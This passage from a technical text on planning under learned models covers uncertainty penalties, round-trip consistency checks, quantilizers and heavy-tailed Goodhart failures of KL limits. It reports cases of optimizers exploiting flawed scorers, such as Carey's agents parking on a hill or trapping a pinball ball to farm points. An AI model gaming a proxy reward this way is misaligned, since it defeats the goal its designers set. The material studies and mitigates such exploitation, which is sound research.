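| Brake late | 9, 10, 9, 10, 2 | **8.0** | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Brake early | 8, 7, 8, 8, 4 | 7.0 | 1.5 | **5.5** | 4 |
| Crawl | 5, 5, 6, 5, 5 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.8 | **5** |

Each rule picks a different plan. If the score is the mean minus κ standard deviations, late braking scores highest for κ below 0.67, early braking for κ between 0.67 and 1.57, and crawling for κ above 1.57. The worst-case score depends on a single network and usually falls as the ensemble grows, which makes the rule stricter.

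Penalizing spread can make sense even for a planner that cares only about the expected return. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, a plan's true return was on average 1/(1 + σ²) times its score, where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring error. If σ differs between plans, the plan with the highest score may not be the best choice. A plan with a score of 3 and σ = 1 has an expected return of 1.5, while a plan with a score of 2.5 and σ = 0.5 has an expected return of 2.0. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from each score roughly corrects for this, but only if the measured spread is larger for plans with larger errors.

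### Penalties when no new data will arrive

Caution matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and no failure ever corrects the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − κ·u(s, a)

The term u estimates the model's error for action a in state s. The paper trains a policy on this penalized reward, but a planner can also sum it along each candidate.

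For a large enough κ, the penalized return in the model provably never exceeds the true return. A policy's predicted and true returns differ only because the model predicts wrong next states. Each error changes the return by the difference in value, meaning expected future return, between the predicted and real next states, discounted by a factor γ because those states come one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The expected difference in value is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any event. Multiplying by γ gives κ = γ/(1 − γ), which is large enough as long as u is at least the total variation distance.

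At γ = 0.99, κ is 99. If the model's probabilities for the next state are off by one percentage point, the penalty is 0.99, almost all the reward a step can earn. Such a strict penalty would rule out nearly every plan, so users tune κ. The proof no longer applies when κ is smaller.

The estimate u is also a heuristic in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as ensemble disagreement, but according to *VIPO* (2025), the original MOPO uses the largest variance that any member predicts. According to the PETS paper, a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values far from the data, so this penalty may be small where the model has the least data. *MOBODY* (2025) measures disagreement instead, by training seven models, taking the standard deviation of their predictions for each dimension of the next state, and using the largest. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs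 neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) also describes a variant based on the largest disagreement between members.

*VIPO* checks these uncertainty estimates with a test that works for any ensemble. It deletes a growing share of a chosen set of transitions, retrains the models and measures the uncertainty at the deleted points. If the estimate doesn't rise as more data are deleted, it isn't useful as a penalty.

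MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time as MOPO, ends the simulated episode once the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues, who developed MOPO, argue for a gradual penalty instead because it allows a few risky steps on the way back to familiar states.

### MPPI with uncertain physical parameters

Sometimes the equations of motion are known and only a few quantities are uncertain, such as the mass of a block. For this case, Abraham, Handa and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control*, draw several sets of parameters and a few candidates for each. Each rollout uses the same parameter set from start to finish. The planner then averages all the rollouts together, weighting each in proportion to p(θ)·exp(−S/λ), where p(θ) is the current probability of its parameter set θ. After each real step, the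 planner raises the probability of the sets that predicted the new state well and lowers the probability of the rest.

In simulation, a robot hand had to turn a die, and the planner was not given the strength of the finger motors. It did about as well as MPPI with the true values and much better than MPPI with wrong ones, and its estimates converged within about four seconds. A real robot arm pushed a block of unknown mass and friction to a target with only ten rollouts per step, each for a different simulated block. The planner estimated the mass at 0.256 kg when the true value was 0.164 kg, because extra friction has much the same effect as extra mass. The real-arm tests included no other planner for comparison.

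The formula has no penalty for disagreement and leans toward optimism. With many rollouts, a plan's total weight depends on the average of exp(−S/λ) over the parameter sets, and the sets in which the plan does well dominate that average. If the five predictions for the car came from five equally likely parameter sets, late braking would get 84 percent of the weight at λ = 1, compared with 70 percent if the planner averaged the returns first. Abraham and colleagues still report cautious behavior, such as light taps on the block at first, possibly because the planner averages pushes that suit different blocks. To score cautiously, a planner has to run every candidate through all the parameter sets and combine the returns before it computes the weights.

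### Why an ensemble misses shared mistakes

Members that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging or comparing their scores doesn't reveal these shared mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that the disagreement among their five reward scorers understated the true spread of the error by a factor of up to 2.8. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part. If the error of the members' average is 2.8 times their standard deviation, about 88 percent of each member's error variance is shared. A larger κ increases the penalty but doesn't help if the members overrate the same plans by similar amounts.

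Shared errors also make an ensemble a poor use of computing time. Suppose the hardware allows 2,000 rollouts per step, and true returns and scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With one model and 2,000 candidates, the chosen plan's true return averages 2.43. With five models and 400 candidates, it averages 2.71 if the models' errors are independent, but only 2.15 if the models share 88 percent of their error variance. The two options are equal when the models share a little over a third of it. This comparison covers only the benefit of averaging, and disagreement between the models may still be worth measuring as a warning.

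Bakshi and Bose tested a cautious ensemble that scores each plan by the mean of the five scorers minus one standard deviation. The planner ran hard search (λ = 0.01), and the table gives average true returns:

| Task and labels | One scorer | Cautious ensemble | Cloned policy, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 504 | 801 | 898 |
| Drawer, human | 216 | 261 | 898 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 436 | 406 | 1,111 |
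| HalfCheetah, crowd | 262 | 295 | 412 |
| Hopper, crowd | 356 | 374 | 502 |

The cautious ensemble opened the drawer in all ten runs with synthetic labels but in only one of ten with human labels. Only the improvement with synthetic labels is clearly larger than the noise. Using all five scorers without the penalty gave 611 on that task, so averaging accounts for about a third of the gain.

Bakshi and Bose attribute the two drawer failures to different causes. With synthetic labels, the planner reaches states that the data never covered, where the scorers disagree and the penalty applies. With human labels, all five scorers learned from the same comparisons, and they agree in giving the failing plans high scores.

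World models have a similar limit. On the wall task with mislabeled positions, Tian and colleagues retrained the prediction network four times and penalized disagreement among these copies and the original. CEM's success rate rose from 39 to 61 percent, but many failures remained. If the copies were trained on the same wrong positions, they probably shared much of the error.

### Comparing a plan with its own prediction

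Tian and colleagues had more success with what they call the round-trip check, which needs only one world model. The model predicts the states that a plan's actions lead to. A second, small network then estimates from two consecutive predicted states which actions would connect them. If the estimate differs from the planned actions, the predicted states are inconsistent with the plan, and the planner adds a penalty.

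The world models in the tests predict one state for every block of five actions. The small network learns from consecutive frames in the world model's training data and predicts the sum of the five actions, because two frames usually can't determine more than that. For example, an agent that moves one unit in each of five steps ends up in the same place as one that moves five units at once and then waits. On the room-changing task, the network explained 96 percent of the variance in the sums. A network trained to predict the five separate actions did no better than always guessing their average.

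Comparing individual actions would also penalize good plans. Suppose a plan's pushes are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2, which add up to 5. A network given only the start and end can at best return the average of all blocks with that sum, which might be five pushes of 1. The squared differences then add up to 4, although the plan is consistent with the network's prediction and the difference between the sums is zero.

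The penalized cost of a plan is

ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r

where ĉ is the predicted cost and r the average squared mismatch over the blocks. The ratio of the standard deviations σ, taken over the current candidates, puts both terms on the same scale. Tian and colleagues chose β from four values on about 50 separate problems per task.

In a simplified version of the wall task, the real agent moves two units per unit of action, but the model predicts only one. To cover ten units, the planner chooses actions that sum to 10, which would carry the agent twice as far as needed. The small network learned from real frames, so it estimates an action sum of 5 from the predicted ten units, and the squared mismatch is 25. The correct plan, with a sum of 5, has a squared mismatch of only 6.25, because the model predicts five units and the network estimates a sum of 2.5. The check can penalize both plans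 and still work, as long as the extra penalty on the bad plan is enough to offset its better score under the model.

The table gives the share of problems that the final plan solved without replanning:

| Task | World model | Planner | Alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 39% | 76% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| Moving a cube | LeWM | CEM | 64% | 79% |
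| Moving a cube | LeWM | MPPI | 62% | 72% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 71% | 75% |
| Reaching with an arm | LeWM | CEM | 37% | 41% |
| Changing rooms | LeWM | CEM | 77% | 81% |
| Pushing a block | LeWM | CEM | 82% | 81% |
| Pushing a block | DINO-WM | CEM | 92% | 88% |
| Changing rooms | LeWM | MPPI | 86% | 80% |
| Point in a maze | DINO-WM | CEM | 100% | 92% |
| Pushing a block | JEPA-WM | CEM | 67% | 52% |

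The first seven rows are the planners that lost at least 14 percent of their solved problems when they searched longer. All seven improved, though the last two gains were too small to be significant. The six planners that lost few problems gained nothing significant, and several did worse. The small gain on the arm fits the method's assumption, because joint torques don't simply add up within a block.

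With replanning, success on the cube task rose from 70 to 81 percent. On the wall task it stayed about the same (88 and 89 percent), because the standard procedure there already stops each search early. The small network trains in 4.5 minutes for the wall and 15 minutes for the cube, and adds 0.2 and 3.1 percent to planning time, respectively.

The check reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. When CEM ran 60 rounds on the wall task instead of 30, its success rate with the check fell from 76 to 65 percent, as large a drop as without the check.

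### Correcting the model or the scorer with new data

A penalty steers the planner away from the model's errors, while training on new data can remove them. The obvious choice is data from the planner's preferred plans. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with DINO-WM and a gradient-based planner. They executed its plans in a simulator, recorded the resulting states, and trained the model further on these trajectories. They compared this with a method that doesn't need a simulator. This second method shifts the recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state.

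| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's trajectories | Trained on shifted recordings | CEM with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Point in a maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

The first three columns use the gradient planner, with 50 problems per setting. Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. They think the predicted cost changed too erratically with the actions, and that training on shifted recordings smoothed it. A sampling planner doesn't follow derivatives, so it may gain less from a smoother cost. In the maze, Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between CEM's predicted and true costs, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that CEM lost no solved problems there.

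New data also has to be correct. CEM solved 42 percent of 50 problems after Tian and colleagues trained the wall model further on the original labels, and 84 percent after the same training on corrected labels. The extra training alone therefore contributed little.

Labeling the planner's own behavior worked better for a learned reward. For the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs with synthetic labels, ran MPPI with it, and then labeled 250 pairs from the resulting episodes the same way. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the ordinary data. With the cautious ensemble added, it scored 975 and opened the drawer in all ten runs, about the same as with 2,000 ordinary labels and above the cloned policy's 898. They tried this on one task, with a program that labels according to the true return. People might label the planner's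 episodes less reliably, especially if they see the same close calls that they marked as ties before.

### What too much caution costs

In the car example, braking early loses 1.75 points on average if the fifth network is wrong and gains 2 points if it is right. It therefore raises the expected return only if the fifth network has at least a 47 percent chance of being right. Crawling loses 4.25 points or gains 3, so it needs a chance of at least 59 percent. A planner that treats the five networks as equally likely gives the fifth a 20 percent chance, so it would take the risk unless a crash is much worse than the return of 2 suggests. If so, the damage should be included in the cost function, where people can see and debate it, rather than in κ.

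Penalties on unfamiliar states also keep the planner close to the recorded behavior, which may be poor. Yu and colleagues wanted MOPO to go beyond the recorded data when the gain justifies the risk. But according to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert behavior even when the data include it.

A remedy can remove good plans along with bad ones. On the room-changing task, limiting actions to the range of the training data cut the share of solved problems that CEM lost from 7 to 1 percent, but overall success fell from 77 to 70 percent. The round-trip check lowered success by 15 points on one block-pushing task. Any penalty is worth testing, before it is adopted, on tasks where the planner already works.

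In MPPI, a penalty can unintentionally increase the selection pressure. If the penalty has the same standard deviation as the predicted cost and is uncorrelated with it, the total cost has a standard deviation √2 times as large. At a fixed λ, this has roughly the same effect as lowering λ by 30 percent. Choosing λ to reach a target effective sample size avoids the problem. CEM uses only ranks, so the scale of the costs doesn't affect it.

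### Planners that seek uncertainty

An optimistic planner adds the spread to the mean instead of subtracting it. In the car example, late braking then scores 11.0 and wins by a wider margin. If the tires slip, all five networks train on the recording, and their predictions move closer together. If they don't slip, the planner has found a faster way through the bend. Optimism is therefore useful for collecting data or labels, provided that a failure does little harm.

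An optimism bonus is a poor rule for a finished machine because it rewards the plans with the most uncertain ensemble predictions. Bakshi and Bose's optimistic CEM planner scored 423 on HalfCheetah, more than hard MPPI search with one scorer, but 195 on Hopper and 260 on the drawer task with synthetic labels. The collapse on the arm tasks persisted without the bonus, so optimism alone doesn't explain it.

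### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends on whether a penalty separates the bad plans from the good ones. You can check this by executing several dozen plans with similar scores and comparing the disagreement and round-trip mismatch of the plans that failed with those of the plans that worked.

- **The failing plans have more disagreement.** An ensemble penalty should help, and κ can start near 1. If most rollouts take place in a simulator and only the reward is learned, the extra scorers cost little.
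- **The failing plans have a larger mismatch.** The round-trip check is the cheaper option for a world model, as long as two consecutive states determine the sum of the actions between them.
- **Neither differs.** The members probably share the error. If the planner can act safely, execute and label its own plans, and check the existing labels for mistakes. If it can't, weaker selection is the safer choice.

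If the plans come from a long search, changing the source of the candidates may help more than changing the score. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded trajectories to propose actions that lead toward a given goal. The same world model could not rank the results of separate gradient searches, but it ranked eight of these proposals with a correlation of 0.28. When it chose among 100 proposals without further optimization, the true distance to the goal was 20.2, compared with 22.8 for the best result of the gradient search. Choosing once among plausible plans apparently exploited the model's errors less than the gradient search, which starts from randomly drawn plans and adjusts them for up to 90 steps.

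## Limiting how hard the planner selects

When no penalty separates the bad plans from the good ones, a planner can still limit how far selection moves it from its base distribution. This doesn't require knowing which plans the scorer overrates. The limit protects the machine only if the base distribution is fairly safe and the machine executes plans that stay within the limit.

### Drawing at random from the top fraction

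Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, announced the year before (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by score and draws one at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it gets closer to always picking the best option.

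The harm a quantilizer does is on average at most 1/q times the harm of the base distribution. To prove this, let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution and h(a) its harm, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops every plan outside the top fraction and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/q, so that they add up to one again. If a plan lies across the cutoff, it keeps only part of its probability. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and the quantilizer's distribution Q satisfies Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

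E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·h(a) = (1/q)·E_D[h].

The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however wrong the scorer is. In the earlier example with crashing plans, one plan in 1,000 crashes with a true return of −3, and the scorer rates it above all the others. A quantilizer then does as follows:

| q | Bound on the crash rate | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
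| 0.1 | 1% | 1.20 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.42 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −3.00 |

The actual crash rate equals the bound in every row, because all the crashing plans fall in the top fraction. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates gave an average true return of −1.05.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under this kind of uncertainty. If a rule makes a plan r times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and that plan is the only harmful one, the expected harm also rises r-fold. Among all rules that keep this ratio at or below r, the one with the highest average score gives the highest-scoring plans r times their base probability until the probabilities sum to one. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/r. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* concludes that the method suits cases where a safe policy is easy to specify and nothing is known about the harm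 except that it is never negative.

The theorem also suggests how to choose q. If the base distribution has an average hidden harm of k, measured in the units of the score, the quantilizer's average true result is at least its average score minus k/q. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a hidden harm of 0.01, the best q is about 0.026, which guarantees an average true result of at least 1.94. With a hidden harm of 0.1, the best q is about 0.18 and the guarantee falls to 0.90.

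*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers plans that can also be better than their scores. If the unscored part can add up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c at q = 0.1. The base distribution may then look harmless only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and selection could keep the harms and lose the benefits. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, only copying the base distribution (q = 1) keeps a guarantee. If the harms have a limit and the benefits don't, either copying or plain maximization offers the best guarantee.

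### The same argument for planners

Suppose a planner draws N candidates from a base distribution, gives them weights that add up to one, and executes one candidate with probability equal to its weight. If no weight exceeds w, no plan becomes more than N·w times as likely as under the base distribution. The same bound applies to any harmful set of plans, because each of the N candidates falls in the set with the base probability and is then executed with probability at most w.

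| Selection rule | Largest possible weight | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n | 1 | n |
| Random draw from the k elites of N | 1/k | N/k |
| Random draw from MPPI weights | the smaller of 1 and exp(C/λ)/N | the smaller of N and exp(C/λ) |

In the last row, C is the range of the costs. The exponential of the worst candidate is at least exp(−C/λ) times that of the best one, so the sum of all N exponentials is at least N·exp(−C/λ) times the best. With 1,000 candidates and a cost range of 4, the ratio is at most exp(4) ≈ 55 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, exp(C/λ) exceeds 1,000, so the bound is no better than for picking the best candidate. A large crash penalty also loosens the bound, because it increases C.

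The planner can also cap the weights directly, by reducing any weight above m/N to m/N and spreading the excess over the other candidates. This limits the ratio to m. A target for the effective sample size is a weaker safeguard. With 1,000 candidates, an effective sample size of 100 still allows one candidate a weight of almost 0.1 and a ratio of 96, whereas a random draw from 100 elites has a ratio of 10.

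Picking the best of ten candidates also has a ratio of at most 10, but with normal scores it gains only 1.54 standard deviations, while a random draw from the best 100 of 1,000 gains 1.75. A planner with spare computing time can therefore gain more under the same limit by drawing more candidates and raising the number of elites in proportion.

A single drawn plan is noisy, and averaging several plans would partly cancel the noise. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, drawing one plan from the weights scored between 167 and 265 on HalfCheetah, and averaging did better there and on the drawer task.

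### Where planners exceed the limit

CEM exceeds the limit because it samples from a new normal distribution fitted to its elites. In the earlier example with a single push, refitting both the mean and the spread to the best tenth makes some pushes 15 times as likely as under the starting distribution, compared with at most 10 times for a draw from the elites. If the planner moves the mean but keeps the spread fixed, the ratio grows without limit as the push gets larger. After five rounds with the spread fixed, the push at the new mean of 8.8 N is about 5 × 10^16 times as likely as under the starting distribution. Five rounds of drawing from the top tenth would allow a factor of at most 10^5.

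MPPI and CEM execute an average of the candidate plans, which can be a plan that the base distribution never produces, such as a path into an obstacle that every good candidate avoids. The bound on a drawn plan then doesn't apply. Bakshi and Bose prove a substitute bound for smooth problems. If the curvature of the true return is at most L, the averaged plan returns at least the weighted average return of the candidates, minus L/2 times their weighted mean squared distance from the averaged plan. Since L is unknown when a robot makes and breaks contact, they measured the effect of averaging instead. Averaging lowered the return by at most 0.05 standard deviations on every task except window opening, where the drop was 0.15, but none of the tasks was chosen to have an obstacle between two good routes.

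Warm starts move the base distribution. In the earlier example of an action that drifts by eight standard deviations over 80 searches, the final sampling distribution is e^32 (about 8 × 10^13) times as dense at the new position as the original distribution. Capping the density ratio at every step doesn't prevent this, because the base for each ratio has already moved. Bakshi and Bose avoid the drift by sampling around the cloned policy's plan at every step, which works only if that policy suits the task.

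### A hundred steps

Even with a fixed base distribution, a planner selects again at every step. Suppose q is 0.1 and, in every state the machine can reach, at most one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is harmful. The quantilizer then takes a harmful action with probability at most 1 in 100,000 per step. Summed over 100 steps, the bound is 1 in 1,000. At 50 steps per second, the sum passes 1 within an hour and the bound becomes useless.

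The condition must hold in every state, including states the base policy would rarely reach. A planner that steers close to a cliff may reach a state where far more than one in a million ordinary actions are harmful.

The bound gives no protection if the harm lies in a combination of steps. Suppose a robot arm moves a cup on a table, and one tenth of its ordinary actions push the cup slightly toward the edge. No single push does any harm, but 100 in a row drop the cup. The base policy would make 100 such pushes in a row with probability 10^−100. If the scorer ranks those pushes highest, the 0.1-quantilizer chooses one at every step and always drops the cup. The quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times more likely at each step, so over 100 steps the bound allows a probability of 10^100 × 10^−100 = 1. MIRI reports the same weakness, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated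 games.

Limiting the ratio for a 100-step sequence to 10 would mean a ratio of 1.023 per step, so the quantilizer could drop only the worst 2.3 percent of the base distribution at each step. If the step scores are normal, independent and additive, this gains 0.055 standard deviations per step, or 5.5 over the sequence. Drawing one complete sequence from the top tenth has the same limit of 10 but gains 17.5, because the planner selects on the total score instead of on each step separately. However, the machine would have to carry out all 100 steps without replanning, and a disturbance along the way would spoil the plan.

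If the harm adds up over the states the machine visits, it is enough to limit how much more often the machine visits each state than the base policy would. This is less strict than limiting whole sequences, but it requires knowing how often the base policy reaches each state. Another compromise is to select rarely. A robot that picks a route every ten seconds and otherwise follows the base policy makes six selections a minute. With q = 0.5, each selection can at most double the ratio, so after a minute it is at most 64.

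### Objections to quantilizers

The most serious objection is that the bound multiplies the base distribution's harm and cannot reduce it. A planner's usual base is random noise around zero or around the last plan, which is not designed to be safe. If 20 percent of random steering plans leave the track, the bound on the crash rate at q = 0.1 is 200 percent, which guarantees nothing. A policy cloned from good demonstrations is a better base, but the planner needs to add noise to it, and on some tasks that noise is itself harmful.

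It is also hard to show that harm is rare enough. If the base policy completes 1,000 runs without a crash, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its crash rate is below about 0.3 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can crash up to ten times as often as the base policy, so the bound on its crash rate is about 3 percent per selected run.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a generative model trained on human behavior as the base distribution for AI systems, but argues that quantilizing probably adds little to it. A small q makes the system more capable by selecting outputs that are rare under the base distribution, and the guarantee weakens at the same rate. Reaching the top fraction q also takes about 1/q samples for a gain of log2(1/q) bits, so gaining 10 bits takes about 1,000 samples. This sampling requirement matters less in robotics, where a processor simulates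 thousands of plans per step.

One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score, not safer than the generative model itself. The commenter thinks they make sense when the base distribution is safe and mild selection is enough for the task, and sees an unsafe base distribution as a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and capability. Another commenter objects that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of a single action has no upper limit, but Taylor's bound doesn't need such a limit. It allows a single plan to be arbitrarily harmful as long as the average harm under the base distribution is small. However, nobody can estimate that average reliably from a few thousand samples if one plan in a million does enormous damage.

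Quantilizers have also had modest results. Carey tested them on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a deliberately misleading reward. In Mountain Car, the reward was for being far to the right, and a standard learning algorithm parked on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. A simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and fell over. In pinball, the program could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

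The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top fraction of human demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01. They beat the reward-maximizing algorithms on all three tasks. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot did substantially better than a network that copied all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. Carey points out that the networks only approximate a quantilizer, and the top 1 percent of 380 recorded games is about four games, which is little to learn from.

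A planner that samples and scores plans avoids this training problem because it can draw directly from the top fraction. According to Carey, researchers who planned with learned models independently arrived at the same idea in 2017.

*When to use quantilization* adds that if scores hardly differ between plans, copying the base distribution is better, because selecting by score could then do harm and would bring no benefit.

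### A limit based on the scorer's error

Taylor's bound assumes nothing about the scorer. With an estimate of how much the scorer's errors vary, a planner can calculate how hard to select. Bakshi and Bose prove a bound for this case, which starts from the predicted gain, the amount by which the weighted average score of the candidates exceeds their plain average. The true gain is the same difference in true returns. The two differ by at most

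σ_e · √χ²,

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the candidates and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the weights from equal weights. An error that is the same for all candidates doesn't count, since it changes no weights. For N candidates and an effective sample size n_eff, χ² is N/n_eff − 1, so a planner that logs its effective sample size already has the number it needs.

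To prove the bound, let r_i be N times the weight of candidate i, so that r_i is 1 without selection, and let e_i be the scorer's error on that candidate. The predicted gain minus the true gain is the average over all candidates of (r_i − 1)(e_i − ē), where ē is the mean error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √χ² · σ_e, the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values. The bound is exact if the scorer overrates every plan in proportion to its extra weight.

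The guaranteed gain is therefore the predicted gain minus σ_e·√χ². For the five candidates with costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and ordinary MPPI weights, it is:

| λ | Predicted gain | √χ² | Guaranteed gain, σ_e = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain, σ_e = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.60 |

Hard selection has the best guarantee of the three when the error is smaller, but only very mild selection is guaranteed not to lose when the error is larger.

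For a given χ², exponential weights are not the best choice. The largest predicted gain comes from weights that rise linearly with the score and are zero below a cutoff, r_i = max(0, (Ĵ_i − c)/λ), where Ĵ_i is the predicted return and c is set so that the weights add up correctly. As λ falls, both the predicted gain and √χ² rise, but each further unit of √χ² adds only λ·√χ² to the predicted gain, and this amount shrinks. In the worst case, the same unit costs σ_e. The best temperature is therefore the one at which

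λ·√χ² = σ_e.

The planner can find it from its own scores with the same search it would use to reach a target KL divergence. In the example, the best linear weights guarantee a gain of 1.03 when σ_e is 0.5 and 0.08 when it is 1.3.

The first unit of √χ² raises the expected score the most, by one standard deviation of the scores, which is 1.41 for the five candidates. If σ_e is at least that large, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all candidates equally.

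Ordinary MPPI at a very low temperature picks the best-scoring candidate, for which √χ² is √(N − 1). This grows much faster with N than the best score does. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and σ_e = 0.5, the guaranteed gain is 0.04 with ten candidates, −2.5 with 100 and −12.6 with 1,000. These are worst-case figures, where nearly all the error is in the winning plan's score. With plain noise, more candidates still improve the true return, as the optimizer's curse example showed.

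Bakshi and Bose checked the rule in 2,042 states, using the simulator to measure the true error spread. The rule never lost, and it gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average, depending on the setting. Ordinary MPPI at λ = 0.01 gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but in its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A planner that selects at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

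### Setting the limit from 100 ranked pairs

In practice, σ_e is unknown, and the disagreement among an ensemble's members can greatly understate it. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. For each pair, someone judges which candidate is really better. The sine formula from the checklist for testing exploitation converts the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way into an estimated correlation ρ. The planner then sets σ_e to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores in the current batch. If the scorer orders 75 percent of the pairs correctly, ρ and the factor √(1 − ρ²) are both 0.71. At 60 percent, the factor is 0.95, and the planner barely favors higher-scoring candidates. At 50 percent or less, it weights all candidates equally.

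They first used the true return to rank the pairs, repeated the calibration with five separate sets of pairs per task, and compared the rule with MPPI at λ = 0.01 on the same five scorers:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Equal weights | Same scorers, λ = 0.01 | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 611 | 840 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 351 | 959 |

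The rule kept 94 percent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86 percent on the plate, and it succeeded in all 50 runs on each. It did slightly worse than equal weights on both, so the scorer contributed nothing there and the rule mostly limited losses. With human labels on the drawer, every calibration resulted in no selection at all. The rule scored 539 on Hopper, above the cloned policy's 502, but 357 on HalfCheetah, below the cloned policy's 412. On the window task, it limited selection too much to match the gain from harder search.

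The guarantee covers only the choice of weights. The return over a whole episode also depends on the sampling noise, the averaging and everything that happens after the 20-step horizon. On the drawer task, hard search's selections themselves reduced return. On the plate task, they increased return within the horizon and the loss came afterward, so a better temperature can't fully fix that loss.

The calibration failed when the person who ranked the pairs shared the scorer's mistakes. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 drawer pairs themselves. When calibrated on rankings from the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer, the planner relied on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, with an average return of 574. When calibrated on the other researcher's rankings, it barely selected among the candidates and opened the drawer in every run, with an average return of 845.

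Ranking mistakes that are independent of the scorer's lower the estimated correlation and make the planner more cautious. If a person overrates the same plans as the scorer, the estimate rises above the true correlation, and having that person rank more pairs won't reveal the error. Both researchers called about 70 percent of the pairs a tie, which made the overestimate worse because the 30 or so remaining pairs were clearer, and a scorer orders clearer pairs correctly more often. After a correction for the share of ties, the first researcher's rankings gave 822 and ten successes. The best precaution is to have someone who did not label the training data rank the pairs.

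### When a limit on KL fails

Many planners and training methods limit the KL divergence, and MPPI does so with a penalty weighted by λ. A KL limit controls the effect of errors as long as very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that such a limit can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, that is, when the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. The proof shifts a small amount of probability onto plans with enormous errors.

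Suppose the chance that the scorer overrates a random plan by more than t is 1/t³. Selection then raises that chance to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average score for any large t:

| Error above | Chance before | Chance after | KL (nats) | √χ² | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 | 316 | 10^7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10,000 | 10^13 |

The minimum rise in the average score is the same in both rows, but the KL divergence falls 500-fold as the errors become more extreme. With a large enough t, selection can raise the average score by any amount under any KL limit, while the true return barely changes. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. The chi-squared divergence and the density ratio both grow from the first row to the second, so a limit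 on either one rules out these shifts.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such distributions exist, but do not claim that every optimizer finds them. For independent errors with light tails, they prove that weakening the KL penalty instead raises the true return without limit, provided the true return has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, and that with long tails optimizing the measure can make the true result worse.

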